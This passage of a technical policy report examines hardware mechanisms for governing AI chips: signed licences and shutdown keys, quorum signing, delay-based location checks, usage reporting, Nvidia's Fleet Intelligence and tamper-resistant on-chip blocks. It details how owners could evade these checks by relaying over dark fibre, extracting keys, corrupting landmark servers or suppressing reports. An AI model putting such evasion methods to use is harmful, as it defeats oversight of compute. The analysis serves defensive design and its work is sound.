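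Forzani added the circuit to two open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit authenticated triggers correctly, rejected replays, and switched the restriction on and off as intended. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at 1.7 GHz. Ma and Forzani expected authentication to account for most of the delay in triggering their throttling circuits. If it took 1,376 cycles there too, it would still take less time than the 5,000 to 80,000 cycles those circuits need to settle at a new speed.

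The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a millionth of it is about 80,000 transistors, enough for two of Petrie's licence-checking blocks. Cost is therefore not a serious objection to authenticating orders on the chip.

These results come from the detailed code description that engineers would use to manufacture the circuit. They show that the logic works, but not whether a finished chip would resist an owner who disturbed its voltage or tried to read out the key. A manufacturer would also have to give each chip its own key.

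Forzani's trigger is a toggle, which is risky when an attacker can block messages. An issuer that doesn't know whether its first trigger arrived might send a second and switch the chip back on. Separate "stop" and "run" commands would avoid this.

Forzani also tried to make the trigger hard to block by hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences, which the GPU would decode with a language model. However, statistical analysis could still pick out the sentences, and the decoding program behaved differently from normal language-model work. An owner who can recognise a trigger can probably discard it, so hiding orders doesn't yet solve the blocking problem that led Petrie to choose licences.

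### Keeping the issuer's keys from theft and loss

The theft of a licence key may go unnoticed for years, because the only sign is that chips in hidden data centres keep working. If a thief uses a stolen shutdown key, the theft becomes obvious immediately, but too late to prevent the shutdown.

Private signing keys are usually protected by a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs messages internally so that the key never leaves it. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a simple version for signing the rules that control an AI system. An official plugs a USB device into a computer. The computer calculates a hash of the rules, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the text, and sends it to the device, which signs it and returns the signature.

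An intruder who takes over that computer can't copy the key, but can send the device the hash of a different text. The device would sign it, because it can't check which text the hash came from. An HSM therefore only limits misuse of the key to the period when the intruder has access. Officials should calculate the hash on a separate computer and compare it with the one sent to the device before they sign.

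Losing a licence key can be worse than having it stolen, because the loss would eventually disable every chip permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. An issuer could also put a second public key on each chip and keep the matching private key offline. Anderson and Fuloria cite the precedent of Microsoft, which includes a spare key for checking updates in Windows and keeps the matching private key in a vault.

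If a thief stole the shutdown key and shut down lawful users' chips, the spare key could also cancel the stolen key and restart the chips. This works only if the main key cannot remove the spare. The spare would help much less if a licence key were stolen, because smugglers would block the cancellation message from reaching chips they already had, making the theft practically irreversible for those chips.

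### Requiring several people to sign

Quorum signing makes both key theft and key loss less dangerous. If a message needs *t* signatures from *n* key holders, an attacker has to compromise *t* holders to forge a message, and signing becomes impossible only when *n* − *t* + 1 holders are missing. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year and a separate 1% chance of losing their key, independently of the other holders.

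| Signatures needed | Compromised holders needed to forge | Missing holders needed to block | Chance of forgery | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

Requiring all five signatures makes forgery almost impossible, but losing one key would block all signing. Every chip would eventually stop because it couldn't get a new licence. A 3-of-5 rule is much safer for licences because it tolerates two lost keys. For shutdown orders, 4-of-5 may be better, because a forged order does its damage at once, while an issuer that can't sign a real one may have other options.

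These probabilities are too optimistic if the holders share a weakness, such as the same model of HSM or the same signing software. A thief can also collect keys over time, so the chance of forgery under the 3-of-5 rule rises to about 1 in 900 over five years. Holders could replace their keys every year, but then the chip must be able to accept new ones, which gives a thief another way to take it over. The chip must also check that the signatures come from different holders, or one person could sign three times.

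Licences are hard for people to supervise because there are so many. The factors in Petrie's nonce calculation imply two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Even one licence per chip a day would mean 23 a second. Each key holder would have to let a computer sign automatically, and an intruder on that computer could obtain signatures without persuading anybody. Shutdown orders should be rare enough for people to read every one, and the keys that sign them can stay offline until needed.

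### Governments as key holders

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement in which major states hold the keys. In its basic arrangement, every approving state must sign any change to the rules in the chips' firmware. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, but a smaller group of these states, such as a majority, can extend that version.

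The smaller quorum for extensions prevents any single state from coercing the others. If extensions also needed every signature, one state could threaten to withhold its own and let all the chips lock down. The threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's and keep using its own.

If extensions are too easy to get, a state could sign stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. The paper suggests keeping each state's key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and can't approve two conflicting versions. It leaves the details to further research.

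As an alternative, the paper considers voting, in which a change needs *k* of *n* votes and some states have more than one vote. It says a state with *n* − *k* votes could block a change by itself, but the state would need *n* − *k* + 1. For example, if a change needs three votes out of five, a state with two votes can't block it because the other three are enough to pass it.

For operating licences, the paper suggests that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. With five states, this is the 1-of-5 rule in the table. No state could have its chips disabled unless all five refused to sign, so none would have to fear a hostile majority. But a state could license its own secret project, and a smuggler would need only one state's stolen key to license smuggled chips.

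The paper also considers a 5-of-5 rule, under which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. Countries that were falling behind could use this power to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A hacker who destroyed one bloc's key could do as much damage as the bloc itself. Rivals who want protection from each other's vetoes will prefer the 1-of-5 rule, while those who most fear an unrestricted race may accept the danger of 5-of-5.

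### Limiting how many chips one theft can reach

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends giving each batch of chips its own key. If an issuer divided a million chips into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would affect only 50,000 of them. The benefit disappears if the issuer keeps all 20 keys in the same HSM. Separate keys are also hard to combine with the paper's plan to build the public key into the circuit, because the manufacturer would have to alter the production masks for every batch.

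The damage from a stolen shutdown key also depends on how the manufacturer distributes the batches. If a data centre's chips all came from one batch, a thief with that batch's key could stop the whole site. If the chips came equally from all 20 batches, the thief could stop only 5% of them. That might still interrupt a large training run, but the operator could restart it on the remaining chips.

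Delaying a shutdown order gives people time to notice if it is false. Anderson and Fuloria proposed that a smart meter should notify the customer and wait perhaps 14 days before switching to prepayment. A chip could announce a shutdown order and keep working for a day while its owner contacted the issuer. Cancelling the order should require different keys from issuing it, or a thief with the issuing keys could undo the cancellation.

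But a delay also gives a hostile owner another day of computing. An issuer would probably want an emergency order that took effect immediately, and a thief would then try to steal the keys for that order. Anderson and Fuloria found the same problem with meters, because power cuts during a shortage couldn't wait 14 days. Emergency orders should therefore need more signatures than ordinary ones.

Even if each order can stop only one chip, an attacker using a server that signs 1,000 orders a second could stop a million chips in 17 minutes. The issuer therefore needs a daily cap on how many chips its orders can stop. A chip can't enforce the cap because it has no record of orders sent to other chips, but the hardware security module (HSM) that holds the signing key could be set to sign no more than 1,000 orders a day. An intruder who went unnoticed for three days could then stop at most 3,000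 chips. A thief who extracted the key from the HSM could still sign any number of orders, so chips should also require a second signature from an HSM at another organisation.

In a real emergency, somebody would have to lift the cap, as with the limit on meter takeovers. One solution is to let any three of the five key holders stop up to 1,000 chips a day and require all five to stop more than that.

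Licences need a different cap, because an intruder can stop chips without signing anything, by changing the issuer's records so that its computers refuse to renew the licences. The issuer could limit how many renewals its system refuses automatically. Once the system reached that limit, it would keep renewing the remaining licences until people had reviewed the refusals.

### Do firmware-signing keys already carry the same power?

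One argument for remote shutdown is that it adds little risk, because whoever holds a chipmaker's firmware-signing key could already sign firmware that stops the chips from working. Anderson and Fuloria noted that software upgrades for smart meters create much the same danger as the meters' off switch.

The argument is strongest for designs that check licences in firmware. Petrie's 2024 design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could replace the public key or remove the licence check. Petrie therefore says the manufacturer's key must also be protected, both from thieves and from employees who might insert a back door. Even if five governments shared control of the licence key, a smuggler with a stolen firmware key could run chips without their approval. FlexHEG would require the approving states to sign the firmware itself, while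 *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting the public key and the check in circuits that firmware can't change.

The argument is weaker for attacks on lawful users. Malicious firmware has to be installed on the chips before it can do harm, and an operator can test an update on a few machines first. A shutdown order or a missing licence stops the chips without the operator doing anything. This difference would largely disappear under CNAS's proposal for updates that owners can't refuse.

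Adding a shutdown key also gives thieves another key to steal. If they have a 1% chance each year of obtaining the firmware key and an independent 1% chance of obtaining the shutdown key, their chance of getting at least one that year is almost 2%. Theft of the firmware key could do more lasting damage, because malicious firmware might disable the mechanism for installing a repair, while a well-designed shutdown order is reversible.

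Nvidia objects that kill switches create single points of failure. Its own firmware-signing key is already a potential single point of failure, although operators' control over updates makes it harder to exploit. The firmware key is therefore worth protecting with a quorum, but adding a shutdown key could still create further risk.

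## Keeping location and usage reports trustworthy

An issuer deciding whether to renew a licence may want to know where the chip is and how much it has computed. Most of that information comes from the chip and passes through computers and networks that belong to the owner under suspicion. A valid signature doesn't show that the measurement in a report is true, and it doesn't stop the owner from withholding the report.

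### How timing a reply limits a chip's location

Delay-based location verification uses the timed challenge described earlier. A landmark server sends the chip an unpredictable nonce to sign, so the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The reply time sets the radius of a circle around the server, and the chip must be in the area where the circles from several servers overlap.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A 10 ms round trip allows at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. The 1,500 km limit given earlier, which assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, is safer because an owner might use radio for part of the route, and radio signals travel at almost that speed.

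These circles can be too large to be useful. In 2024, a typical round trip between Microsoft's data centre regions in Seoul and Busan took 10 ms, according to the LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. The two cities are only about 320 km apart, but a 10 ms reply only places a chip within 1,000 km of Seoul, a circle that includes Beijing. To rule out China, which is 390 km from Seoul across the Yellow Sea, a server in Seoul would need a reply within 3.9 ms over fibre. An honest chip in Busan would normally miss that deadline, so the verifier would need another server close to Busan.

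The response time the server measures includes the signal's travel time, the chip's processing time and any delay the owner adds. The owner can increase the total but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so added delay can hide where a chip is but can't make it look closer than it is. Suppose a chip 300 km from the server normally replies in 3 ms. If its owner adds 20 ms, the server can determine only that the chip is within 2,300 km.

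### How a distant chip can still pass

Even replies from a chip that is where it should be take indirect routes and wait in queues, so the verifier has to accept some that take much longer than the minimum set by the speed of light. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the owner of a diverted chip could exploit this allowance by renting dark fibre, which is unused cable that can provide a faster private route than the ordinary internet.

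Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how far away a chip could hide:

*d* = *c*<sub>f</sub>(*T* − *T*<sub>min</sub>)/2.

Here *T* is the slowest reply the verifier accepts, *T*<sub>min</sub> is the fastest honest reply, and *c*<sub>f</sub> is the speed of light in fibre. Each millisecond between the two times lets the owner add about 100 km of cable.

Their design puts a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, so replies don't pass through the owner's computers. They simulated an owner who had moved the chip and was relaying its messages over fibre to an approved 5G base station. With a low-latency 5G service, *T* − *T*<sub>min</sub> was 2.6 ms. The verifier rejected 27% of replies relayed 150 km, 99% of those relayed 250 km, and all of those relayed 300 km or more.

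Ordinary 5G performed far worse. The chip could transmit only once every 10 ms, and a relayed message often arrived in time for the same slot as an honest one, which hid the extra travel time. The verifier rejected 0.4% of replies relayed over 1,000 km, and rejected all of them only when the distance reached 2,000 km. Both simulations had one chip per base station and no other traffic, so they don't show how well the system would work in a busy data centre.

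The usual defence on the internet is to take many measurements from many servers, which makes it harder to fake one location consistently. An internet provider working with the owner could weaken this defence.

The LessWrong post proposes correcting for congestion by subtracting an ordinary ping's time from the signed reply's time. If a ping to the registered site takes 10 ms and the signed reply takes 31 ms, the extra 21 ms suggests that the chip is somewhere else. But the owner could delay ordinary pings by 20 ms, which would reduce the difference to 1 ms. The verifier should therefore also check the total time of the signed reply, because delaying pings doesn't shorten it.

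An owner who extracts the chip's private key can defeat the scheme by putting the key in a cheap device at the approved site and moving the chip anywhere. The device will answer promptly with a valid signature, so the landmark servers will correctly measure the distance to the device instead of the chip. Adding more servers won't help.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. The manufacturer would record how each chip responds to certain tests before selling it, and servers would later repeat the tests and time the answers. In small trials, this method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs. Recognising an honest chip is easier than detecting an owner's imitation of one, so until someone has tested fingerprints against such imitation, they are better treated as an addition to the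 main defence, which is keeping the key inside the chip.

### Attacks on the landmark servers

An attacker may find it easier to overload the landmark servers or corrupt their clocks than to interfere with the chips. More servers help only if the verifier combines their results carefully. Suppose a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shanghai, about 3,700 km away. An honest server in Kuala Lumpur measures a round-trip time of 40 ms, which means the chip is within 4,000 km. A corrupted server nearby reports 2 ms, which would mean the chip is within 200 km. The smaller circle lies inside the larger one, so a verifier who only looks for the overlap will find no contradiction and accept the false location.

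The verifier should instead require several nearby servers to confirm that the chip is close to its registered site. If three out of five must agree, an attacker has to corrupt three to fake a location. But an outsider who disables any three can make every chip in the area fail the check, including those at their registered sites. The servers should therefore use different networks and operators, so that one attack is less likely to affect three of them. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol by Sheng and colleagues that tolerates a certain proportion of compromised servers.

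*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private arrangement in which the chip contacts the landmark server and does the timing itself. The chip could then report only that it is in a permitted area. The server wouldn't need to identify the chip, which would also make it harder for a corrupted server to target a particular chip with false results. But the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock, because an owner who could slow it would shorten the measured time and make the server seem closer.

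### Suppressed and forged usage reports

The speed of light limits how far away a chip can be when it answers a location check, but no outside measurement sets a firm limit on how much work a usage meter can miss. The verifier therefore has to rely more on protecting the meter and comparing different records.

| Attack | What the verifier wrongly concludes | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a report | The chip did no work in that period | Number the reports and give a lifetime total in each |
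| Alter a report in transit | The chip did less work | Have the chip sign the total |
| Tamper with the meter | The chip did less work | Protect the meter and compare it with a second one |
| Leave some chips out | The training run was smaller | Check the reports against a register of chips and the connections between them |
| Divide the work between sites | No single run was large enough to matter | Add up reports from different owners |
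| Mix in irrelevant calculations | The chip was doing some other kind of work | Use several indicators to classify the work |

A simple defence against missing reports is for every report to give the chip's total usage since manufacture. If an owner discards Tuesday's report, Wednesday's will still include Tuesday's work, which would be lost if each report covered only one day. The owner could hide that work permanently only by withholding every later report too, which would be much more noticeable. The chip must keep its total through power cuts, in memory that the owner can't reset.

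Dividing a training run is harder to detect because every report can be true. For example, five cloud companies could each perform 2 × 10^24 operations for the same customer, which is a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Together they would reach it. The verifier would need to know that the five jobs belonged together, and it couldn't learn that from the chips' totals.

Irrelevant calculations are less of a problem when a rule limits only the amount of computation, because they add to the reported total. They matter when a rule treats AI training differently from other work, such as weather forecasting.

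### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can establish

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centre operators monitor their GPUs, and has since made it part of its effort against smuggling. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring the service for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Under the wider requirement of 30 November, some AI cloud providers outside the United States must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs.

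The system depends on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on the host computer. It sends information such as temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. The agent is read-only and can't change how a GPU operates, so an intruder in the cloud service couldn't use the agent's normal functions to stop chips. A malicious update to the agent could still damage the host, as with any software.

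Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two most recent generations. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings daily or on request, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer this on the Hopper generation, although Hopper's H100 can produce attestations for other purposes.

Someone who controlled the host could do the following:

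| Aim | Hopper | Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sending reports | Possible, but Nvidia can see that they are missing | The same |
| Falsify temperature or usage data | Possible by altering the agent | Probably possible, because the published description covers signatures only on integrity measurements |
| Invent a GPU that doesn't exist | Possible | Not without a genuine chip's key |
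| Pass off altered firmware as genuine | Possible | Not without defeating the chip's root of trust |
| Hide a GPU that was never enrolled | Possible | Possible |

Whether the host's owner could fake a location depends on details that Nvidia hasn't published. An Nvidia official said the software would use communication delays to estimate location about as well as other internet-based services (*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*). If the chip signs each timed challenge, the owner has to defeat the timing check or steal the chip's signing key. If the software agent on the host does the timing and the chip only attests to its firmware, the owner could run the agent at the approved site and forward the attestation requests to a chip abroad, because the attestation would prove that a genuine chip had answered but not where that chip was.

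TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement starts or exactly how it checks location. Nvidia also hasn't announced a penalty for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Fleet Intelligence can help an honest provider prove that it still has its chips, but the public evidence doesn't show how well it would expose a dishonest provider.

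### False alarms

Even a very reliable check produces many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips once a day, and each honest chip has a 0.1% chance of failing because of congestion or some other accident. The verifier will receive

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false flags a day,

or 36,500 a year. If ten chips have really been smuggled and fail every check, only about one flag in eleven will be genuine.

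The verifier could wait for three failures in a row before flagging a chip. If the failures are independent, an honest chip has a one-in-a-billion chance (0.001³) of failing three given checks in a row. Across 100,000 chips checked daily, that is about one false flag every 27 years. The smuggled chips would still be flagged within three days.

This calculation doesn't allow for hardware that breaks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 data centre GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 450 of the 100,000 chips would stop responding each year, more than one a day, and would fail every later check. The verifier needs a way for operators to report a broken chip and, at least sometimes, prove that they still have it.

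Requiring consecutive failures can also let a careful smuggler escape detection. In the *5G CATS* simulations, a chip relayed over 50 km failed only about 1% of its checks, so it would take about a million checks, on average, to fail three in a row. Rajaraman and colleagues instead flag a chip that fails nine of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip with a 0.1% failure rate has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged in a given set of 1,000. Their rule flagged 14 of 20 chips relayed over 50 km and all 20 at 100 km.

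The rule needs frequent checks to be useful. At 100 km, it took a median of 374 checks to flag a chip, which would be more than a year of daily checks or 16 days of hourly ones. A verifier could use both rules, one to catch chips that stop answering and the other to catch chips that fail unusually often.

Neither rule helps when honest chips fail for the same reason. An attack that disables the landmark servers makes all 100,000 chips fail together, however unlikely three accidental failures would be. If the verifier repeats failed checks one minute apart, the attack needs to last only a few minutes. Spacing the checks over several days makes the attack harder but delays the discovery of real smuggling. Before counting failures against a chip, the verifier should see whether other chips using the same servers or network failed at the same time.

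### Accuracy and cost

Nobody appears to have published a field test of how often delay-based verification correctly locates AI chips when their owner is hostile. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on the H100 but give no accuracy figures for it. The closest work to a field test is in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which checks a cloud provider's claim about where a rented GPU is. It times connections to public landmarks, uses the speed of light to draw a circle around each landmark showing how far away the GPU could be, and rejects any claimed location outside the area where the circles overlap. This can expose a false claim, but it can't distinguish between two places inside the overlap.

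The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a study of location verification by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen in September 2026. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found timing checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best approach would probably combine timing checks with a small number of inspections.

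Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that running a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip for a million chips. An earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gave a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years.

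Investigating false alarms could cost as much as running the servers. Assuming an invented but modest $200 of staff time per flag, the 36,500 annual flags in the earlier example would cost $7.3 million to investigate. A better rule for deciding which failures to investigate might therefore save more money than cheaper servers would.

### Why a missing report should lead to an investigation

A missing report may mean that a smuggler unplugged the chip, or that the chip broke, lost its connection or went into storage. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing checks can't track chips during shipping and warehousing, because a chip has to be running and connected to answer. The problem is lasting in an isolated data centre, where staff can carry licences in by hand but can't deliver a timing reply within milliseconds.

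The pattern of failures suggests where to start:

| What stops reporting | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Breakdown, storage or theft | Ask the operator to account for it |
| One data centre | Network fault, sabotage or an owner hiding a move | Contact the site by another route, then inspect if the silence continues |
| Chips at many unrelated sites | Faulty or attacked landmark servers | Stop counting failures and check the servers |

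A smuggler could attack the servers as a distraction while moving chips. But the chips would have to pass new checks once the servers recovered, so ignoring failed checks during the attack would only delay discovery of the smuggling.

The investigation itself needs protection against forgery. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers shipped servers to China and filled a data centre with dummies that had copied serial-number stickers. Inspectors who only read the labels could have counted every chip as present. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. A cheaper option is to ask an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chip had left the country.

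Investigations are slower than an automatic shutdown, and a smuggler can use the chips in the meantime. The US export-control agency is also short of staff and money, so it might take a long time to investigate some flags. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do part of the work. They would use verification to detect violations, with enforcement only after an investigation confirms one. The proposed Chip Security Act would similarly require location checks without giving anyone the power to disable a chip.

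If a failed report stops a chip automatically, anyone who can interfere with the reports can cause a false shutdown. Under the harshest rule, which permanently disables a chip after one failed check, accidental failures alone could do serious harm. When Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this rule with a 0.1% failure rate per check, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. At one check a day, the same rule would disable about 31% of an honest fleet in a year.

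Their own design is more forgiving, because a chip that stops can start again after its next successful check. Each success gives the chip a short-lived lease, similar to an operating licence, and the chip stops if the lease runs out. In a replay of the simulated checks, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. However, cutting the radio link for long enough still stops a chip, and a saboteur who jammed a base station could stop every chip it served.

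The saboteur might not need to cut the link, because delaying the replies could be enough. In the low-latency simulation, the fastest honest reply arrived 2.6 ms before the deadline, so adding slightly more than that to every reply would make every honest chip fail. Most users wouldn't notice such a small delay. With ordinary 5G, the saboteur would have to add more than 39 ms. A tighter deadline catches chips smuggled a shorter distance from the approved site, but it also lets a saboteur stop lawful chips with a smaller delay.

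To prevent outsiders from stopping chips by blocking their reports, the issuer can keep renewing licences while people investigate a missing report, and refuse renewal only if they find that someone has diverted the chip. Blocked reports could still create a great deal of work for the investigators, and a smuggler would gain some extra computing time while the investigation continues.

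## Building the mechanism into hardware without making the chip fragile

To stop an owner from removing the licence check or reading the chip's keys, a designer can rely on the firmware and counters that AI chips already have, seal each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises it, or spread thousands of small checking circuits across the chip. Each option can also shut down a lawful owner's chip by mistake.

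### Firmware and counters already on the chip

Changing the firmware is the fastest option because it works on chips already in data centres. An owner would have to find a flaw in the firmware or make the chip run altered firmware to get round it. Secure boot should block altered firmware, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that an electrical disturbance can make an unprotected chip accept a bad signature. Designers can make this harder by repeating important checks and comparing the results. An attacker has to repeat the electrical attack on each chip, but can use a firmware flaw on every chip with the same version. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the protected code small and proving mathematically that the most critical parts are correct.

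Recent attacks on server processors suggest that current hardware offers little protection against a determined owner. Many of these processors support confidential computing, which keeps a cloud customer's data encrypted in memory so that the cloud company's own software can't read it. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical physical attacks on this protection. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail worked against the latest Intel and AMD products and broke attestation for Nvidia GPUs, which relies on those processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way the processors encrypt memory, and explains that fixing the weakness requires changing the hardware.

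Intel and AMD said that they don't design their products to resist attacks requiring physical access. That makes sense for a cloud service, where the customer trusts the company hosting the machine not to attack the chip, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains. *TEE Anchor* points out that a well-guarded data centre keeps attackers away from the machines, but this doesn't help a regulator who suspects the company that employs the guards.

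Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracted the root secret on which attestation depends. Giving each chip its own secret slows an attacker much less if software can easily extract each one.

Ansari would still use existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate. A large provider has a lot to lose if a regulator catches it tampering, whereas a smuggler has already accepted the risk of getting caught.

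### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and can block its work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours placing it where all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through it, for example in the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the data centre. To bypass it, the owner would have to open the enclosure without setting off its sensors, or find a flaw in the guarantee processor. Each enclosure would have to be opened separately, but a software flaw would work on every guarantee processor.

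Ansari considers this design easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, because engineers can concentrate on one boundary. The design also creates a single point of failure. If the guarantee processor breaks, the owner can't use the working GPU behind it.

Engineers have built sealed enclosures for decades, mainly for small processors that hold cryptographic keys. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest US government rating for physical security, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost would determine whether a state could unlock 10,000 chips or only a handful. AI chips are also harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200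 watts, and an enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools.

Sealing a whole rack would be easier than sealing each GPU. But one successful break-in would then free every GPU in the rack, and staff couldn't open the enclosure to replace a failed one. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about an 80% chance of losing at least one within five years. With four spares, the chance of still having 72 working GPUs after five years would be about 97%. These figures assume that GPUs fail independently, and they ignore failures in the rack's other parts.

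### Thousands of blocks spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a design in which each security block controls a small but necessary function, such as steering packets of data left or right. To bypass the off-switch, an owner would have to disable thousands of these blocks without damaging the logic around them. This is harder because the security transistors sit right next to the logic they control. On the most advanced chips, the features are also too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve.

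An owner who managed all this on one chip would have to repeat the edits on the next. A flaw in the block's logic would be more useful, because the owner could exploit it on every block of that type. The owner could also look for a route through the chip that avoids the blocks, so the manufacturer has to audit the layout to make sure none exists.

The main block needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which the paper rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total.

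Ansari thinks this budget looks tight. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to stop secrets leaking through side channels, such as power use or timing, and to resist faults that an attacker induces. Adding these protections to each block would take more space and power.

The side-channel part of the objection applies mainly to the variant that shares a secret key with the issuer. The main block checks signatures with a public key, so it holds no secret to leak. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the area of a protected encryption circuit for the secret-key variant at 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process. That figure must be wrong, because the circuit needs thousands of gates and only a few dozen fit in that area. Both kinds of block need protection against induced faults.

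Even so, the extra circuitry probably wouldn't make the design unaffordable. If it tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a rough guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1% to 2%, or at 5% if regulations require the feature. A designer could also keep the total at 0.5% by using only about 3,300 of the larger blocks.

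Time may be a bigger obstacle than chip area. The same report estimates that chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts work, to replace older chips in the most advanced AI development.

| Design | What the owner has to defeat | Whether success carries over to other chips | What could stop a lawful chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firmware and counters | Secure boot or the firmware's own checks | A firmware flaw does; an electrical attack needs repeating | A faulty update |
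| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Tamper sensors or the processor's software | A software flaw does; each enclosure needs its own break-in | A false tamper alarm or a broken guarantee processor |
| Embedded blocks | Thousands of separate circuits | A flaw shared by all the blocks does; physical edits need repeating | A fault in any one block |

### How often the blocks would stop a working chip

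Any block can halt the chip, so if each of 10,000 blocks had an independent one-in-a-million chance of halting it falsely in a year, the chip's yearly risk of a false shutdown would be about 1%. A company with 100,000 chips would have roughly 1,000 false shutdowns a year, or nearly three a day.

How much harm faulty blocks do depends on whether restarting the chip clears the fault. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Faulty blocks would have added about 24 interruptions, or 5%. But if the faults were permanent, the share of GPUs that operators have to replace each year would more than triple, from 0.45% to about 1.45%.

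Nobody has built these blocks, so the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. Ordinary wear would probably cause far fewer failures than that. If the blocks added 0.5% to the chip's transistor count and their transistors were as reliable as the others, the replacement rate would rise only from 0.45% to about 0.452%. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent lawful use, but says the methods that keep a chip's other circuits reliable should work here too.

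Unlike other circuits, though, the blocks contain parts meant to stop the chip. If every block has an interference detector, ordinary electrical noise could trigger any of the 10,000 detectors and reset that block's usage allowance.

The circuit that carries licences to the blocks is another weak point, because if it breaks, none of the blocks can renew their licences. A bug in its firmware could stop every chip of that model. The circuit needs little protection against smugglers, though, because an owner who controls it still can't forge a licence.

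### What it costs to tolerate a faulty block

Letting the chip run with one failed block would prevent nearly all of these shutdowns. The chance of two or more blocks failing in the same year is about 0.01²/2, or 0.00005, so shutdowns among 100,000 chips would fall from 1,000 a year to about five. How much this weakens security depends on how the chip works around the failed block.

The issuer could send a signed repair command that bypasses a faulty block. But the chip would then contain a built-in way to bypass every block, and an attacker might find out how to activate it without the command. Limiting each chip to one or two bypasses would help, as long as the attacker couldn't also defeat the limit.

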